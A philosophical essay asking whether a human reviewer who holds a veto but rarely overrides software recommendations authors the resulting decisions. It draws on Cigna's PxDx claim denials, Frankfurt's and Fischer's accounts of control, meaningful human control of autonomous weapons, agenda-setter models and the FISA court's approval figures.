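# Whether a Human Veto Suffices for Authorship When the Human Rarely Overrides AI Recommendations

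## What a veto is and what it means to author a decision

In many institutions, software now recommends a decision, such as denying an insurance claim or detaining a defendant before trial, and a human reviewer holds a veto, the power to stop or replace that decision before it takes effect. These institutions generally describe the result as the reviewer's own decision. But many reviewers very rarely use the veto, and people disagree about whether holding it is enough to make the decisions theirs.

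This question arose at the American health insurer Cigna in March 2023, when the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the company denied claims. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that pace, the denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time.

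Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. A physician sends Cigna a bill with a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays and no company doctor sees the claim. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, whose signature appears on the denial letter. Many American states require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds. Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors signed in batches without opening the patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

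One of the letters went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The medical director who signed the letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying that the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read the medical record and found the test justified, seven months after van Terheyden had taken it.

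Cigna disputes much of this account. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and said it applies the software to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, only after the patient has had the treatment. It added that the denials make up less than 1% of its total claims. On a longer page about the process, Cigna stated that it pays 94% of PxDx claims automatically, and that medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match and have no incentive to deny them. A physician reviews these claims individually, receiving no more than 50 at a time, according to a trade-press summary of the reply, Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. Cigna and its former doctor both describe batches of 50 but disagree about what a doctor does with each batch.

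Cigna members had sued in California a few days before the press release. Asking the judge to dismiss the case, Cigna (2024) called the original article "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that its medical directors can review claims and either approve or deny them, which amounts to a veto. The argument failed, at least at that stage, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Judge Dale Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button" when an insurance plan promises a medical director's determination. A judge must take the plaintiffs' allegations as true at this stage, so the ruling did not establish what the doctors did. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied the allegation about the 1.2 seconds and denied that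 PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The two sides were still taking depositions in August 2026, when they filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

Suppose that ProPublica's figures are right and that, as Cigna says, any of its doctors could have refused any of the denials. Were the denials then the doctors' decisions? Someone might say they were, because Cigna would have paid for van Terheyden's blood test if the doctor had wanted it to. Others would reply that no doctor had formed any view about the test when the first letter went out, so nothing in that letter came from a doctor's thinking.

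### Advice, approval and objection

How much we can learn about a person from the veto they hold depends partly on how the institution has set it up. Three arrangements are common, and they differ in what happens when the person does nothing.

Under *advice*, the person decides and the recommendation is one input among others. A doctor who reads a scan and also sees a program's suggestion still has to write a diagnosis, and there is none until she does. Under *approval*, the software produces a decision that takes effect only if a person approves it. Under *objection*, the decision takes effect unless a person objects in time.

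Suppose a reviewer falls asleep for an hour while 60 recommendations arrive. If each one needs her approval, none takes effect, and somebody will eventually notice the queue. Her silence amounts to a refusal, or at least a delay, and any decision that does go through required some act of hers. If recommendations take effect unless she objects, all 60 do, and the record looks exactly as it would if she had studied every one and agreed. Her silence counts as consent, whether she agreed, missed a warning or was absent. An institution that relies on objection therefore needs separate evidence even to establish that its reviewers were at their desks.

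Approval has a weakness of its own, which is that the act behind each decision can be very thin. On paper the PxDx denials fall under approval, since a doctor has to sign. But if a doctor submits 50 at once, as the former employee described, each claim in the batch goes through unless the doctor picks it out, and that is how objection works. The click proves that a doctor was present. It proves nothing about the thirty-seventh claim. (The claims that Cigna pays automatically fall under none of these arrangements, because no reviewer sees them first.)

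Some reviewers can also modify a recommendation. With only a veto, a reviewer must accept or reject the whole recommendation, and rejecting it on a PxDx claim means that Cigna pays. A reviewer who can modify recommendations might cut a course of physiotherapy from ten sessions to six. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, lists modifying a single output alongside halting and overriding it, and gives the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a patient. This is more than a veto because the reviewer supplies part of the final content. A radiologist who rewrites two sentences has a good claim to have authored those two, but it is still an open question whether she authored the sentences she left unchanged.

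### Cause, control, answerability and authorship

Calling a decision "the doctor's" may mean several things. A person *causes* a decision if it would not have been made without something they did. They *control* it if they can change or stop it. They are *answerable* for it if others may rightly demand an explanation or a remedy from them. And they *author* it if its content comes from their own weighing of the case.

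A person can cause a decision, have control over it or be answerable for it without authoring it. Imagine a city housing office where software ranks applicants for flats and turns down a family. A clerk caused the refusal by mistyping the family's income, since they would have got the flat without that error. A technician had control because he could have stopped the program at any time that day. The head of the office was on leave, but she is answerable because she must explain the refusal to the family and put it right. None of these people judged that the family should go without a flat.

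In the housing office, the relations fall to different people. A reviewer with a veto is a harder case because one person has them all. A Cigna medical director causes the denial by signing it, controls it by being able to refuse, and answers for it by name in the letter. Even together, these relations don't amount to authorship, because if the clerk also had the technician's switch and the head's duties, the clerk would still have no view about the family. A defense of the medical director's authorship needs a further argument, perhaps that a person who knows they can stop a decision and lets it stand has thereby taken a position on it.

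Answerability is the relation people most easily mistake for authorship, because both come up when something has gone wrong and someone asks who decided. An institution can make a reviewer answerable for a decision with a line in a job description, but it cannot make them its author that way, because authorship depends on what the reviewer actually judged. Reviewers can therefore be answerable for decisions they did not author, to their detriment. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people with the responsibility for preventing harm but not the agency to do it, creating an illusion of human control.

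They call oversight effective if it makes harm from the AI system less likely and less severe. A reviewer could meet that standard by catching a few dangerous errors a year, but that would leave open who authored the thousands of decisions she let through.

Authorship also doesn't require the reviewer to disagree with the software or to be right. The Cigna doctor who heard van Terheyden's appeal reached the same result as the software. If that doctor read the records, as the letter implies, the denial on appeal rested on a reason the doctor found in them. The outside reviewer thought the conclusion was wrong. Even so, the appeal doctor has a better claim to have authored a denial than the colleague who signed the first letter, at least if former employees described the batches accurately.

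### Overrides, rubber stamps and automation bias

An *override* is one use of the veto, in which the reviewer decides against the recommendation. The *override rate* is the share of all recommendations that the reviewer overrides, so someone who refuses 4 out of 200 has a rate of 2%. The rate depends on how often the software is wrong as well as on how well the reviewer checks, so a low rate alone does not show that the reviewer was careless. Neither ProPublica's article nor Cigna's public reply gives an override rate for PxDx. The company's 94% is instead the share of claims that it paid without sending them to a medical director. The override rate would be the share of flagged claims that the doctors then chose to pay, which may be recorded in the nearly 2.1 million pages of documents that Cigna has handed over in the California lawsuit.

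*Rubber-stamping* is approving recommendations without a judgment that could have led to refusal. The number of approvals doesn't determine whether a reviewer is rubber-stamping, since someone who reads 1,000 files may find all 1,000 recommendations sound. Signing them unread would be rubber-stamping even if they were all sound. When ProPublica asked Maryland's insurance regulator about PxDx, the regulator wrote that under state law, company doctors are expected to be objective and flexible in evaluating each case, and that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping the output of the matching software" would find it difficult to comply. The regulator was responding to a reporter's description of the process and had not investigated it.

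*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, and it can affect even a conscientious reviewer. A doctor might read that the patient has bone pain and that the treating physician suspects a deficiency, yet sign the denial on the assumption that the software had accounted for both. A rubber-stamper signs without reading that far. Because both doctors sign the denial, the override rate doesn't distinguish automation bias from rubber-stamping.

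### How often, at what cost, with what knowledge

Whether a rarely used veto makes the reviewer the author depends on how often the reviewer refuses, how hard it is to refuse and what the reviewer knows. None of these is enough alone. A reviewer who refuses one in ten recommendations at random has an override rate of 10% without having judged any of them. A reviewer who knows each file and can refuse freely may have judged every case, even after a year without a refusal. Knowledge and the difficulty of refusing also affect whether a person can intervene usefully. Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer must be able to recognise when action is called for and have the control to carry it out, and that the effort and expense of intervening affect whether it is feasible.

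Refusing took time at Cigna, where medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases, according to ProPublica. A doctor who stopped to open files would have cleared fewer. Alan Muney, the former chief medical officer who helped develop the process, said that manually reviewing every rejection would have meant hiring many more medical directors. Careful review could also put a doctor's job at risk, according to Debby Day, a medical director who checked patient files that nurses had prepared. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reported that Day kept finding the wrong name, body part or disease in those files. She said her bosses put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster or face possible dismissal.

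Day's corrections also depended on what she could see. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation, and Day's correction averted an almost certain denial. Doctors who handled PxDx claims had less information. Two of them told ProPublica that the claims routed for denial lacked even basic details such as the patient's race and gender. Cigna says it covers these procedures only for specific diagnoses, more than 200 of them for the vitamin D test, so the codes show whether a claim qualifies. If that is right, a doctor needs to know little beyond the codes, but also has very little left to judge, which makes it harder to see why the denial would count as a doctor's decision.

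## Whether readiness to intervene is enough

There is an argument that a reviewer can author decisions she never refuses. It goes like this:

1. A person authors whatever happens under their guidance.
2. Something can happen under a person's guidance without their intervening, so long as they are ready and able to intervene.
3. A reviewer who holds a veto is ready and able to intervene.

If all three claims are true, the reviewer authors every decision she lets through, even if her override rate is zero.

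### The coasting driver

The claim about guidance comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Frankfurt asked what makes a movement something a person does rather than something that merely happens to them. The usual answer was that a movement is an action if the right mental state causes it, so I raise my arm if my wish to raise it makes it go up. But suppose a climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The wish so unnerves him that his grip slips. His wish caused the rope to fall, but he did not let go on purpose, because he seems to have lacked control over the movement.

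Frankfurt himself held that a movement is a person's action if it is under their guidance while it occurs. His example is a driver whose car coasts downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt held that the car still moves under the driver's guidance because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could do so more or less effectively. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) quotes the passage and defends the view, calling guidance a passive form of control.

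Other philosophers have since built theories of action on the capacity to intervene, but they disagree about what it must include. *Agentially Controlled Action*, a paper that criticizes these theories, describes several versions. Levy's 2013 version requires the capacity and the opportunity to stop or continue a movement intentionally, which fits a reviewer with an "approve" and a "refuse" button almost exactly. Helen Steward's 2012 version mentions preventing a movement, stopping it, reversing it and changing its direction and speed. A bare veto offers much less than that. A reviewer who can also modify recommendations is closer to Frankfurt's driver, who can steer as well as brake.

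Di Nucci has proposed a further condition: an action is intentional only if one can reasonably expect the person to know or find out what they are doing. Someone who dials an unfamiliar number and reaches a friend has not intentionally called that friend. A Cigna doctor who signs a batch of denials intentionally signs denials, but whether she intentionally refuses a test to a patient with bone pain depends on whether one could reasonably expect her to find out about the pain.

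Philip Pettit (2018), in *Three Mistakes about Doing Good (and Bad)*, takes a similar view of control. For Pettit, to act is to control for a result, which means producing it both as things are and across a range of ways they might have been. Suppose a cowboy wants to get a herd of cattle to the railroad. If the cattle head there of their own accord, the best thing he can do is nothing, but he would turn back any animal that strayed. His control over the herd may then be "wholly virtual", since it depends entirely on what he would do if needed.

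The cowboy has his own destination, and he would have turned the herd around if it had set out for another town. This suggests a test for a reviewer who lets through the software's recommendation to deny a claim. If she would have stopped a recommendation to pay the same claim, she was controlling for the denial much as the cowboy controls for the railroad. If she would have let either one through, the software's recommendation determined the outcome. Pettit makes the related point that someone who merely allows a harm usually controls for it less robustly than someone who brings it about, because the harm might not occur if another person stepped in to prevent it.

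Even robust control may fall short of authorship. Pettit compares a person's control to that of a building's temperature system, which keeps the rooms within the right range in nearly any weather. Nobody would say the system authors the temperature, because it has no view about how warm the rooms should be.

### Black and Jones

Nine years before he described the driver, Frankfurt described another man who stands ready to intervene and does nothing. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) attacks the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. In its example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, which later writers usually make the killing of a man called Smith. Black prefers not to intervene unless he has to, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide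 against the action, Black will make him do it by a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain. Black can predict a refusal because, say, Jones's face always twitches beforehand.

Jones decides for his own reasons to kill Smith, so Black never has to act. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, even though he could not have done otherwise.

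Frankfurt was interested in Jones, but Black is the relevant comparison for reviewers. Black watches closely, knows what sign to look for, and can impose the outcome he wants. He is at least as ready and able to intervene as the driver, and he has more power than most reviewers, since a veto may only block an outcome. If people author whatever they stand ready to correct, then Black authored the decision to kill Smith. Few would say that he did. Black may be guilty of a plot, but Jones weighed the matter and decided.

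The case also suggests that an author doesn't need a veto. A medical director might read a patient's file, conclude that a test is unnecessary and sign the denial, unaware that a fault has disabled her veto. By Frankfurt's reasoning the fault is irrelevant, because it played no part in what she did. Her denial rests on her own judgment, just as the killing rests on Jones's. The philosopher P. S. Greenspan discusses a later example of Frankfurt's, in which someone takes a drug for its effects, unaware that he is addicted and would have taken it anyway. The addiction is a "backup factor" that plays no role in what actually happens, and the same is often true of an unused veto.

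Frankfurt's two papers may be incompatible, however. Di Nucci points out in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* that the 1969 argument requires Jones to kill Smith whether or not Black steps in, since otherwise Jones could avoid killing him. But if Black takes over Jones's brain, Jones can no longer adjust or stop his body's movements. On the 1978 account, Jones does not guide those movements, so they are not his actions. Smith dies by Jones's hands, but blaming Jones would be like blaming a policeman's baton. Jones could therefore have avoided killing Smith, and the case no longer shows that someone can be responsible without having an alternative.

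One might reply that Black need not take over completely. He could act like a passenger who grabs the wheel just long enough to make the car take an exit, then gives it back to the driver. Di Nucci answers that Jones was about to do something else and would go back to it as soon as he regained control. Black would have to keep intervening, which amounts to taking over.

Di Nucci prefers the guidance view to the 1969 example. He notes in a footnote that, surprisingly, Black seems on this view to take part in what happens even when he does nothing, because he can still correct or inhibit what Jones does.

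Someone who accepts this can say that a reviewer takes part in every decision she could have stopped, but then so do her supervisor and the technician who could switch the software off. Taking part in this sense is too common to make anyone the author. Someone who finds it absurd that Black takes part by waiting has a reason to doubt that readiness amounts to guidance. The conflict between the two papers doesn't make Black the author either, because Di Nucci agrees that when Black stays out of it, Jones acts freely and for his own reasons.

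### Gravity, Jones and breathing

If the driver authors the car's descent and Black does not author the killing, their readiness to intervene can't be what separates them. The difference seems to lie in what each is ready to correct. Only gravity is moving the car, so any judgment about where it should go has to come from the driver, whereas Black is ready to correct a judgment that Jones has already made.

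Suppose first that the AI is like gravity. The reviewer then resembles the driver, and the argument from readiness looks good. But the driver chose the road and the destination before he sat back, and he can predict where the car will go because gravity pulls every car the same way. Recommendation software gives different answers for different people, often by a method the reviewer didn't choose and couldn't describe. The comparison works best for very simple software that the reviewer understands completely, such as a filter she set up herself to reject duplicate claims from a clinic.

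If the AI is like Jones, the reviewer resembles Black, and being ready to intervene does not make the decisions hers. Someone or something else must then be the author. To call the software the author, we would have to say that it has reasons of its own, and Cigna insists that PxDx only matches codes. The author may instead be whoever decided which diagnoses justify a vitamin D test, since that person's judgment shapes each denial more than the reviewer's signature does.

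But there may be no such person, because nobody may have foreseen or intended what a complicated system recommends in a particular case. Even then, being the only agent involved doesn't make the decision the reviewer's. People can intervene in their own breathing, and no other agent is involved, yet they don't usually decide to take each breath.

*Agentially Controlled Action* uses breathing as its main counterexample to the capacity theories. When sensors in the body detect a build-up of carbon dioxide, the brainstem adjusts the rhythm and depth of breathing. A person can take over at any moment, and does so when out of breath. If the capacity to intervene were enough, every breath would be an action, perhaps even during sleep. Defenders of the capacity theories reply that our control over breathing is too limited to count, since nobody can stop breathing for good. The paper's counterexamples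 to this reply are swallowing and posture, which a determined person could control indefinitely but which the body usually manages by itself.

The brainstem is closer to recommendation software than either gravity or Jones is. It adjusts to changing conditions but is not a rival agent. The absence of another agent does not make ordinary breathing something the person does.

An outcome need not have an author. If a city allots flats by lottery, the official in charge authors the decision to hold the draw, but nobody authors the result that one family wins and another loses, even though the official could cancel the draw before the result takes effect.

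### Whether a veto holder is ready

A reviewer's readiness to use her veto depends on what she is doing and what she can see at the time, not just on having the veto.

*Agentially Controlled Action* considers what happens if the coasting driver closes his eyes or lets his mind wander to an argument at work. The brake still works, but he no longer controls the car. The paper argues that he was never really passive while he was paying attention, because he controlled the car by following its speed, predicting its path and repeatedly deciding to leave the wheel alone. A defender of the capacity theories could reply that the distracted driver has lost the capacity to intervene in time. On either account, a reviewer who isn't paying attention is not guiding the decisions she is meant to review.

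Watching is of little use unless the reviewer can tell when to act. Without the twitch, Black would not have known when to use his potion. A reviewer likewise needs some noticeable sign that a recommendation is wrong. Debby Day had such a sign at Cigna when a nurse's notes named the wrong body part. A doctor who sees only two codes has no such sign if the mistake lies in something the codes leave out, such as a symptom. The same reviewer can therefore be ready for one kind of error and unready for another. We need to look at the evidence on judges, clinicians and military operators to learn how often reviewers are ready in practice.

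A reviewer who is fully ready to intervene reads every case, would recognise a mistake and would act on it. By the time she lets a recommendation through, she has formed a view about it, and that view is a much better reason than the veto for calling the decision hers. The argument from readiness succeeds for her, but only because being ready involves judging the case.

The reviewer may also have judged very little. A lifeguard at a crowded pool is watching, knows the signs of drowning and would dive in if needed. She has judged that the swimmers are safe, but she is not the author of their swimming. Similarly, a reviewer who looks only for gross errors has judged that a denial isn't grossly wrong, which is a weaker judgment than that the patient should not have the test.

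### Responsibility for not stopping a decision

A reviewer who did not author a decision may still be responsible for failing to stop it. John Martin Fischer's distinction between two kinds of control helps explain how. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (1997), Fischer says a driver has *guidance control* when he actually steers the car to the right, and *regulative control* if he could also have steered it elsewhere. Usually a driver has both. But suppose the steering is broken so that the car would go right whatever he did. If he happens to steer right, he has guidance control but not regulative control. Fischer adds that an instructor with dual controls could take the place of the fault by standing ready to force the car to the right.

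Fischer ties moral responsibility to guidance control, but he uses "guidance" differently from Frankfurt. Frankfurt's driver guides the car without touching the wheel, while Fischer's guides it by steering. A veto is a form of regulative control because it is a power to make things go differently. A driving instructor with a spare brake pedal has something like this power, but the learner guides the car while the lesson goes well.

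For Fischer, guidance control of an action requires that the process that actually led to it could have responded to a good reason to act differently. The person must also recognise reasons in a reasonably coherent pattern. A doctor who signs 50 denials without opening the files, as former Cigna employees described, would still stop for some reasons, such as a warning that the system had crashed, so she probably has guidance control of the signing and can be responsible for what follows from it. But nothing about the thirty-seventh patient could have changed what she did. She could have opened that patient's file, but then a different process would have led to the decision. She can therefore be responsible for the denial without having judged anything about the patient.

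When recommendations take effect unless someone objects, the reviewer may not even sign anything. Fischer extends the account to such omissions. Roughly, a person is responsible for failing to do something if the failure came from their own reasons-responsive process and acting would have made a difference. Suppose John sees a child struggling in the sea and walks on because he can't be bothered to help. If sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child, he is not responsible for failing to save the child, though he may be responsible for not trying. In a second case there are no sharks, but John would have felt an irresistible urge to do something else if he had begun to consider a rescue. He never considered one, so the urge never arose. Fischer holds him responsible for not saving the child in this case, because the urge had nothing to do with why he walked on.

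If a supervisor would always reverse a reviewer's refusals, the reviewer is like John with the sharks. She can be responsible for not trying to stop a wrongful denial, but not for failing to stop it. If her refusal would have held, she is more like the forest ranger in an example Fischer takes from Alison McIntyre. The ranger sees a fire coming and could stop it by burning the timber in its path, but is too lazy to do it. He did not start the fire, but he is responsible for letting it spread.

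Inattention is also a weak excuse. In a case that Fischer borrows from Randolph Clarke, Sam promises to babysit and forgets. Sam is responsible for not showing up because he is responsible for forgetting. A reviewer who falls asleep while 60 recommendations take effect may likewise have to answer for them, even though she authored none of them.

These cases also bear on the idea that a person who knowingly lets a decision stand has taken a position on it. John did take a position when he decided to walk on. A reviewer who considers stopping a denial and doesn't has likewise authored her choice not to intervene. Whether she also authored the denial depends on her reason. If she let it stand because she thought the patient didn't need the test, she had a reason for the denial itself, so the denial is hers. If she let it stand because opening the file would have hurt her monthly score, her reason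 had nothing to do with the patient, and she authored only her choice not to intervene.

### Tracking and tracing

Fischer later developed his theory with Mark Ravizza. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, applied it to machines in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They were responding to a debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners agreed that such weapons should remain under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed account of what this meant.

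Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person might have too little information or too few options, as when the job is to push a button whenever a light goes on. Even someone whose actions affect the outcome may be unable to respond appropriately, or may misunderstand what the system can do. They propose two necessary conditions instead.

The *tracking* condition requires the whole decision-making system, people and software together, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. It must do so across a range of possible cases, so a good record isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but it relied on snow in the background and would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. A supervisor would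 have had nothing to override until such a photograph appeared, and might have felt fully in control.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must meet both parts. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody satisfies the condition, even if many people could have called off the attack.

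Neither condition mentions a veto. A system's behaviour may trace back to a designer and track the reasons of legislators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open that a future weapon could be under meaningful human control without an operator approving each attack. A system could therefore meet both conditions even if the reviewer at the end of the process authors none of its decisions. The account is a standard for whole systems and does not settle whose decision a particular denial or attack was.

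Atay Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that the account pays too little attention to cases in which the reasons don't single out one best choice. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither has to be better, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. A system can identify every relevant reason in such a case and still have to pick between the options. Designers could give each reason a precise weight so that one option always comes out ahead, but Kozlovski argues that this may impose a ranking that doesn't exist.

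Tracing has problems too. Kozlovski discusses a version of a case by Baum and colleagues in which Herbert, a human resources executive, has the final say on hiring. An accredited system recommends rejecting an applicant, April, and Herbert does so, justifiably unaware that the system is biased against Black women. He can't explain why it rejected her, and the rejection reflects none of his values. He might have refused if he had seen the system's reasons. But suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A when the reasons would equally have allowed patient B. The doctor might learn that A's age counted in A's favour, which shows that A was an acceptable choice but not why A should get the organ rather than B. If she simply endorses the recommendation without access to the value judgments behind it, Kozlovski argues, there is a gap in whose decision it was.

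This is a hard case for the argument from readiness because the doctor can be fully attentive and well informed. She would step in if the recommendation were wrong, but patients A and B are both acceptable choices, so she would also have approved B if the system had recommended B. Her veto protects patients against mistakes but leaves the choice between A and B to the software.

How much this matters depends on how often the reasons run out, and Kozlovski calls for real cases to establish that. One proposal is for systems to make no recommendation when this happens, though they would be much less useful if such cases are common. A system could also tell the doctor that either patient would be an acceptable choice and give the considerations for each. She would then have to choose herself.

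## When someone else sets the options and the standards

One objection is that a reviewer with only a veto is a gatekeeper and not an author, however attentive she is. She can read every file, understand it fully and refuse without penalty, but she still only accepts or rejects what someone else composed. Similarly, a film censor who watches every film to the end and bans the bad ones hasn't made any of them.

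One reply is that the people who draft decisions know she is there and write with her in mind, so her views shape what reaches her even if she never refuses any of it. A model from political science helps show how far this reply holds.

### Offers made to be accepted

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied local votes in which officials propose a budget and the public can only approve or reject it. They called the proposer the *agenda setter*. In Oregon, a school board needed voters' approval each year to spend more than a sum set by a formula based on the district's 1916 spending. That sum was the *fallback*, the most a district could spend if voters said no, and in many districts it was zero.

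The model also works with a single reviewer. Suppose a home-care company proposes how many hours of care a patient should get each month, from 0 to 100, and an official at her insurer approves or refuses. The official thinks 50 hours would be right and judges any other number by its distance from 50. The company charges by the hour and wants 90. If the official refuses, the patient keeps the 20 hours she has now.

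Twenty hours is 30 short of what the official wants, so she will accept anything within 30 hours of 50, from 20 to 80. The company knows this and offers 80. (She is indifferent at exactly 80, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. Otherwise the company would offer 79.) She approves, and if this happens every year, her override rate is zero.

Suppose the patient already has 45 hours. The official will accept only 45 to 55 hours, so the company offers 55. In general, if the official wants *r* hours and the fallback is a smaller number *s*, the most she will accept is 2*r* − *s*. Each hour taken off the fallback adds an hour to the offer, until the offer reaches the 90 hours the company wants.

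| Hours if she refuses | Hours she would accept | Company's offer | Hours the veto takes off 90 | Distance from the 50 she wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 to 95 | 90 | 0 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| 45 | 45 to 55 | 55 | 35 | 5 |

The official approves all three offers. Her veto has no effect in the first row, but in the last it makes the company propose 35 hours less than it wants, so a zero override rate doesn't show that she has no power. An unused veto can still leave the outcome far from what she wants, however. With a fallback of 20 she ends up with 80, which she considers exactly as bad as refusing. Her opinion that 50 is right matters to the company only because it limits what the company can get her to approve.

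Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters can be better off if officials may raise some taxes without asking them, a result they admitted looks perverse. In the example, letting the company provide 45 hours without approval raises the fallback from 20 to 45, and the official gets 55 hours instead of 80. Her veto covers fewer hours, but the result is closer to the number she thinks best. The model likewise predicts that Oregon districts with a larger guaranteed sum would often end up with smaller school budgets. Romer and Rosenthal were still preparing to test that prediction.

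### Recommenders that want nothing

The home-care company has an aim and knows exactly what the official will accept. The model assumes both of these, as well as a single vote, no uncertainty and a fallback the proposer can't change. Several of these assumptions don't hold for ordinary recommendation software.

The company wanted 90 hours and came down to 80 because it expected a refusal. A program that matches codes has no such target and doesn't predict refusals, so its recommendations aren't set at the limit of what the reviewer would accept. It might recommend 50 hours because its rule happens to match her judgment, or 95 because the rule is bad. It would recommend the same number if nobody could refuse, so a veto over it changes an outcome only when someone uses it. If the reviewer almost never refuses, her defenders can't claim that her veto shaped the recommendations in advance. Either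 she would accept nearly all of them if she examined them, or she is approving some that she would reject.

Software that has been given an aim may still fail to anticipate refusals. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), a language model played three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative asked for a plan, another chose the single plan to put to a vote, and a single "no" gave every group its fallback. In one game, the fallback gave the three groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan that would give them 51, 58 and 60, but the first proposed one that would give them 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, and everyone got the fallback. The first could see all the payoffs and a reminder that it needed three yes votes. It had also passed over a plan that would have given its own group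 57 points and left both of the others better off.

Ali ran 60 such games with two versions of the proposer in each. Under 83 of the 120 offers, one group would have lost points, and that group's representative vetoed every one. One version of the proposer could also see how many groups each plan would benefit. It won acceptance for a plan that helped everyone in 31 of its 60 games, compared with 6 for the other version. Each proposer had only one chance per game, so we can't infer from this result how a system would behave after being refused a thousand times.

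The games also illustrate a limit on the veto that holds whatever the proposer wants. The second representative's veto protected its 42 points but couldn't secure the 58 it had asked for, because only the proposer could put that plan to a vote. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) similarly argue in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that, in research teams that include AI, whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives the others see can shape a decision without having the right to approve it.

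The people behind the software may well have aims. An insurer could tighten its criteria until reviewers began to refuse the denials, then loosen them slightly. The insurer would then be the agenda setter, and Romer and Rosenthal's model would apply after all. The reviewer would have one advantage over the voters in that model, who vote only once, because she can refuse 80 hours today in the hope of being offered 60 next month, if someone is keeping track of her refusals.

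### A court that approves nearly everything

There is good evidence that a rarely used veto gives the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court influence. The court rules in secret on the government's requests to wiretap or search for foreign intelligence, and critics called it a rubber stamp because it approved more than 99% of applications.

The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton (2013), replied in letters to members of Congress that this figure counts only final applications. The government normally submits a draft at least a week earlier. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses. The judge reads both and forms a preliminary view, which the lawyer passes on to the government. The government can then add facts, narrow its request, ask for a hearing, go ahead unchanged or give up. By the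 time it files a final application, it generally has a good idea of what the judge will do.

Judge Walton also reported that from July through September 2013, 24.4% of the matters submitted involved substantive changes that resulted from the court's questions or actions. The public radio station KBIA (2013) reported this as the court demanding changes to 24.4% of applications, but the judge's claim was looser. He counted changes to the information the government supplied as well as changes to the powers it received, so an application that gained a paragraph of evidence counted as much as one that lost half its surveillance period. He also cautioned that whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, "can be a judgment call". He believed the three months were typical, but the court had only just begun counting.

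The law professor Stephen Vladeck told the magazine CIO that the data were "practically useless" without knowing more about what the court was objecting to. KBIA pointed out that the letters could also support an accusation that the court works too closely with the government, since its staff may meet government lawyers two or three times a week. The approval rate would be about 99% whether the staff used those meetings to extract concessions or to help the government get its applications approved.

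More recent figures differ widely depending on whether the count starts from draft or final applications. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and modified its orders in eight of them, or about 3%. The federal courts' administrative office starts from drafts and includes physical searches. Of the 257 applications it recorded, the court granted 157 as proposed and changed or refused the other 100 (39%), modifying 82, denying 15 in part and denying three in full.

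A judge who shortens a wiretap or adds a reporting requirement has written part of the order, which is more than a veto alone allows. But the government still chose whom to watch, and the judge never learns of anyone it left out. Judges therefore seem to author some of a surveillance order's terms but not the decision to seek it.

The court keeps its lawyers' analyses and its judges' notes, so someone with clearance could compare drafts with final orders and see who changed what. No record exists of applications that government lawyers never drafted because they expected a refusal, and an institution could claim any number of those. If an insurer says its reviewers shape recommendations without refusing them, we should ask to see some recommendations that changed because of what a reviewer said.

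### Learning from a reviewer's past choices

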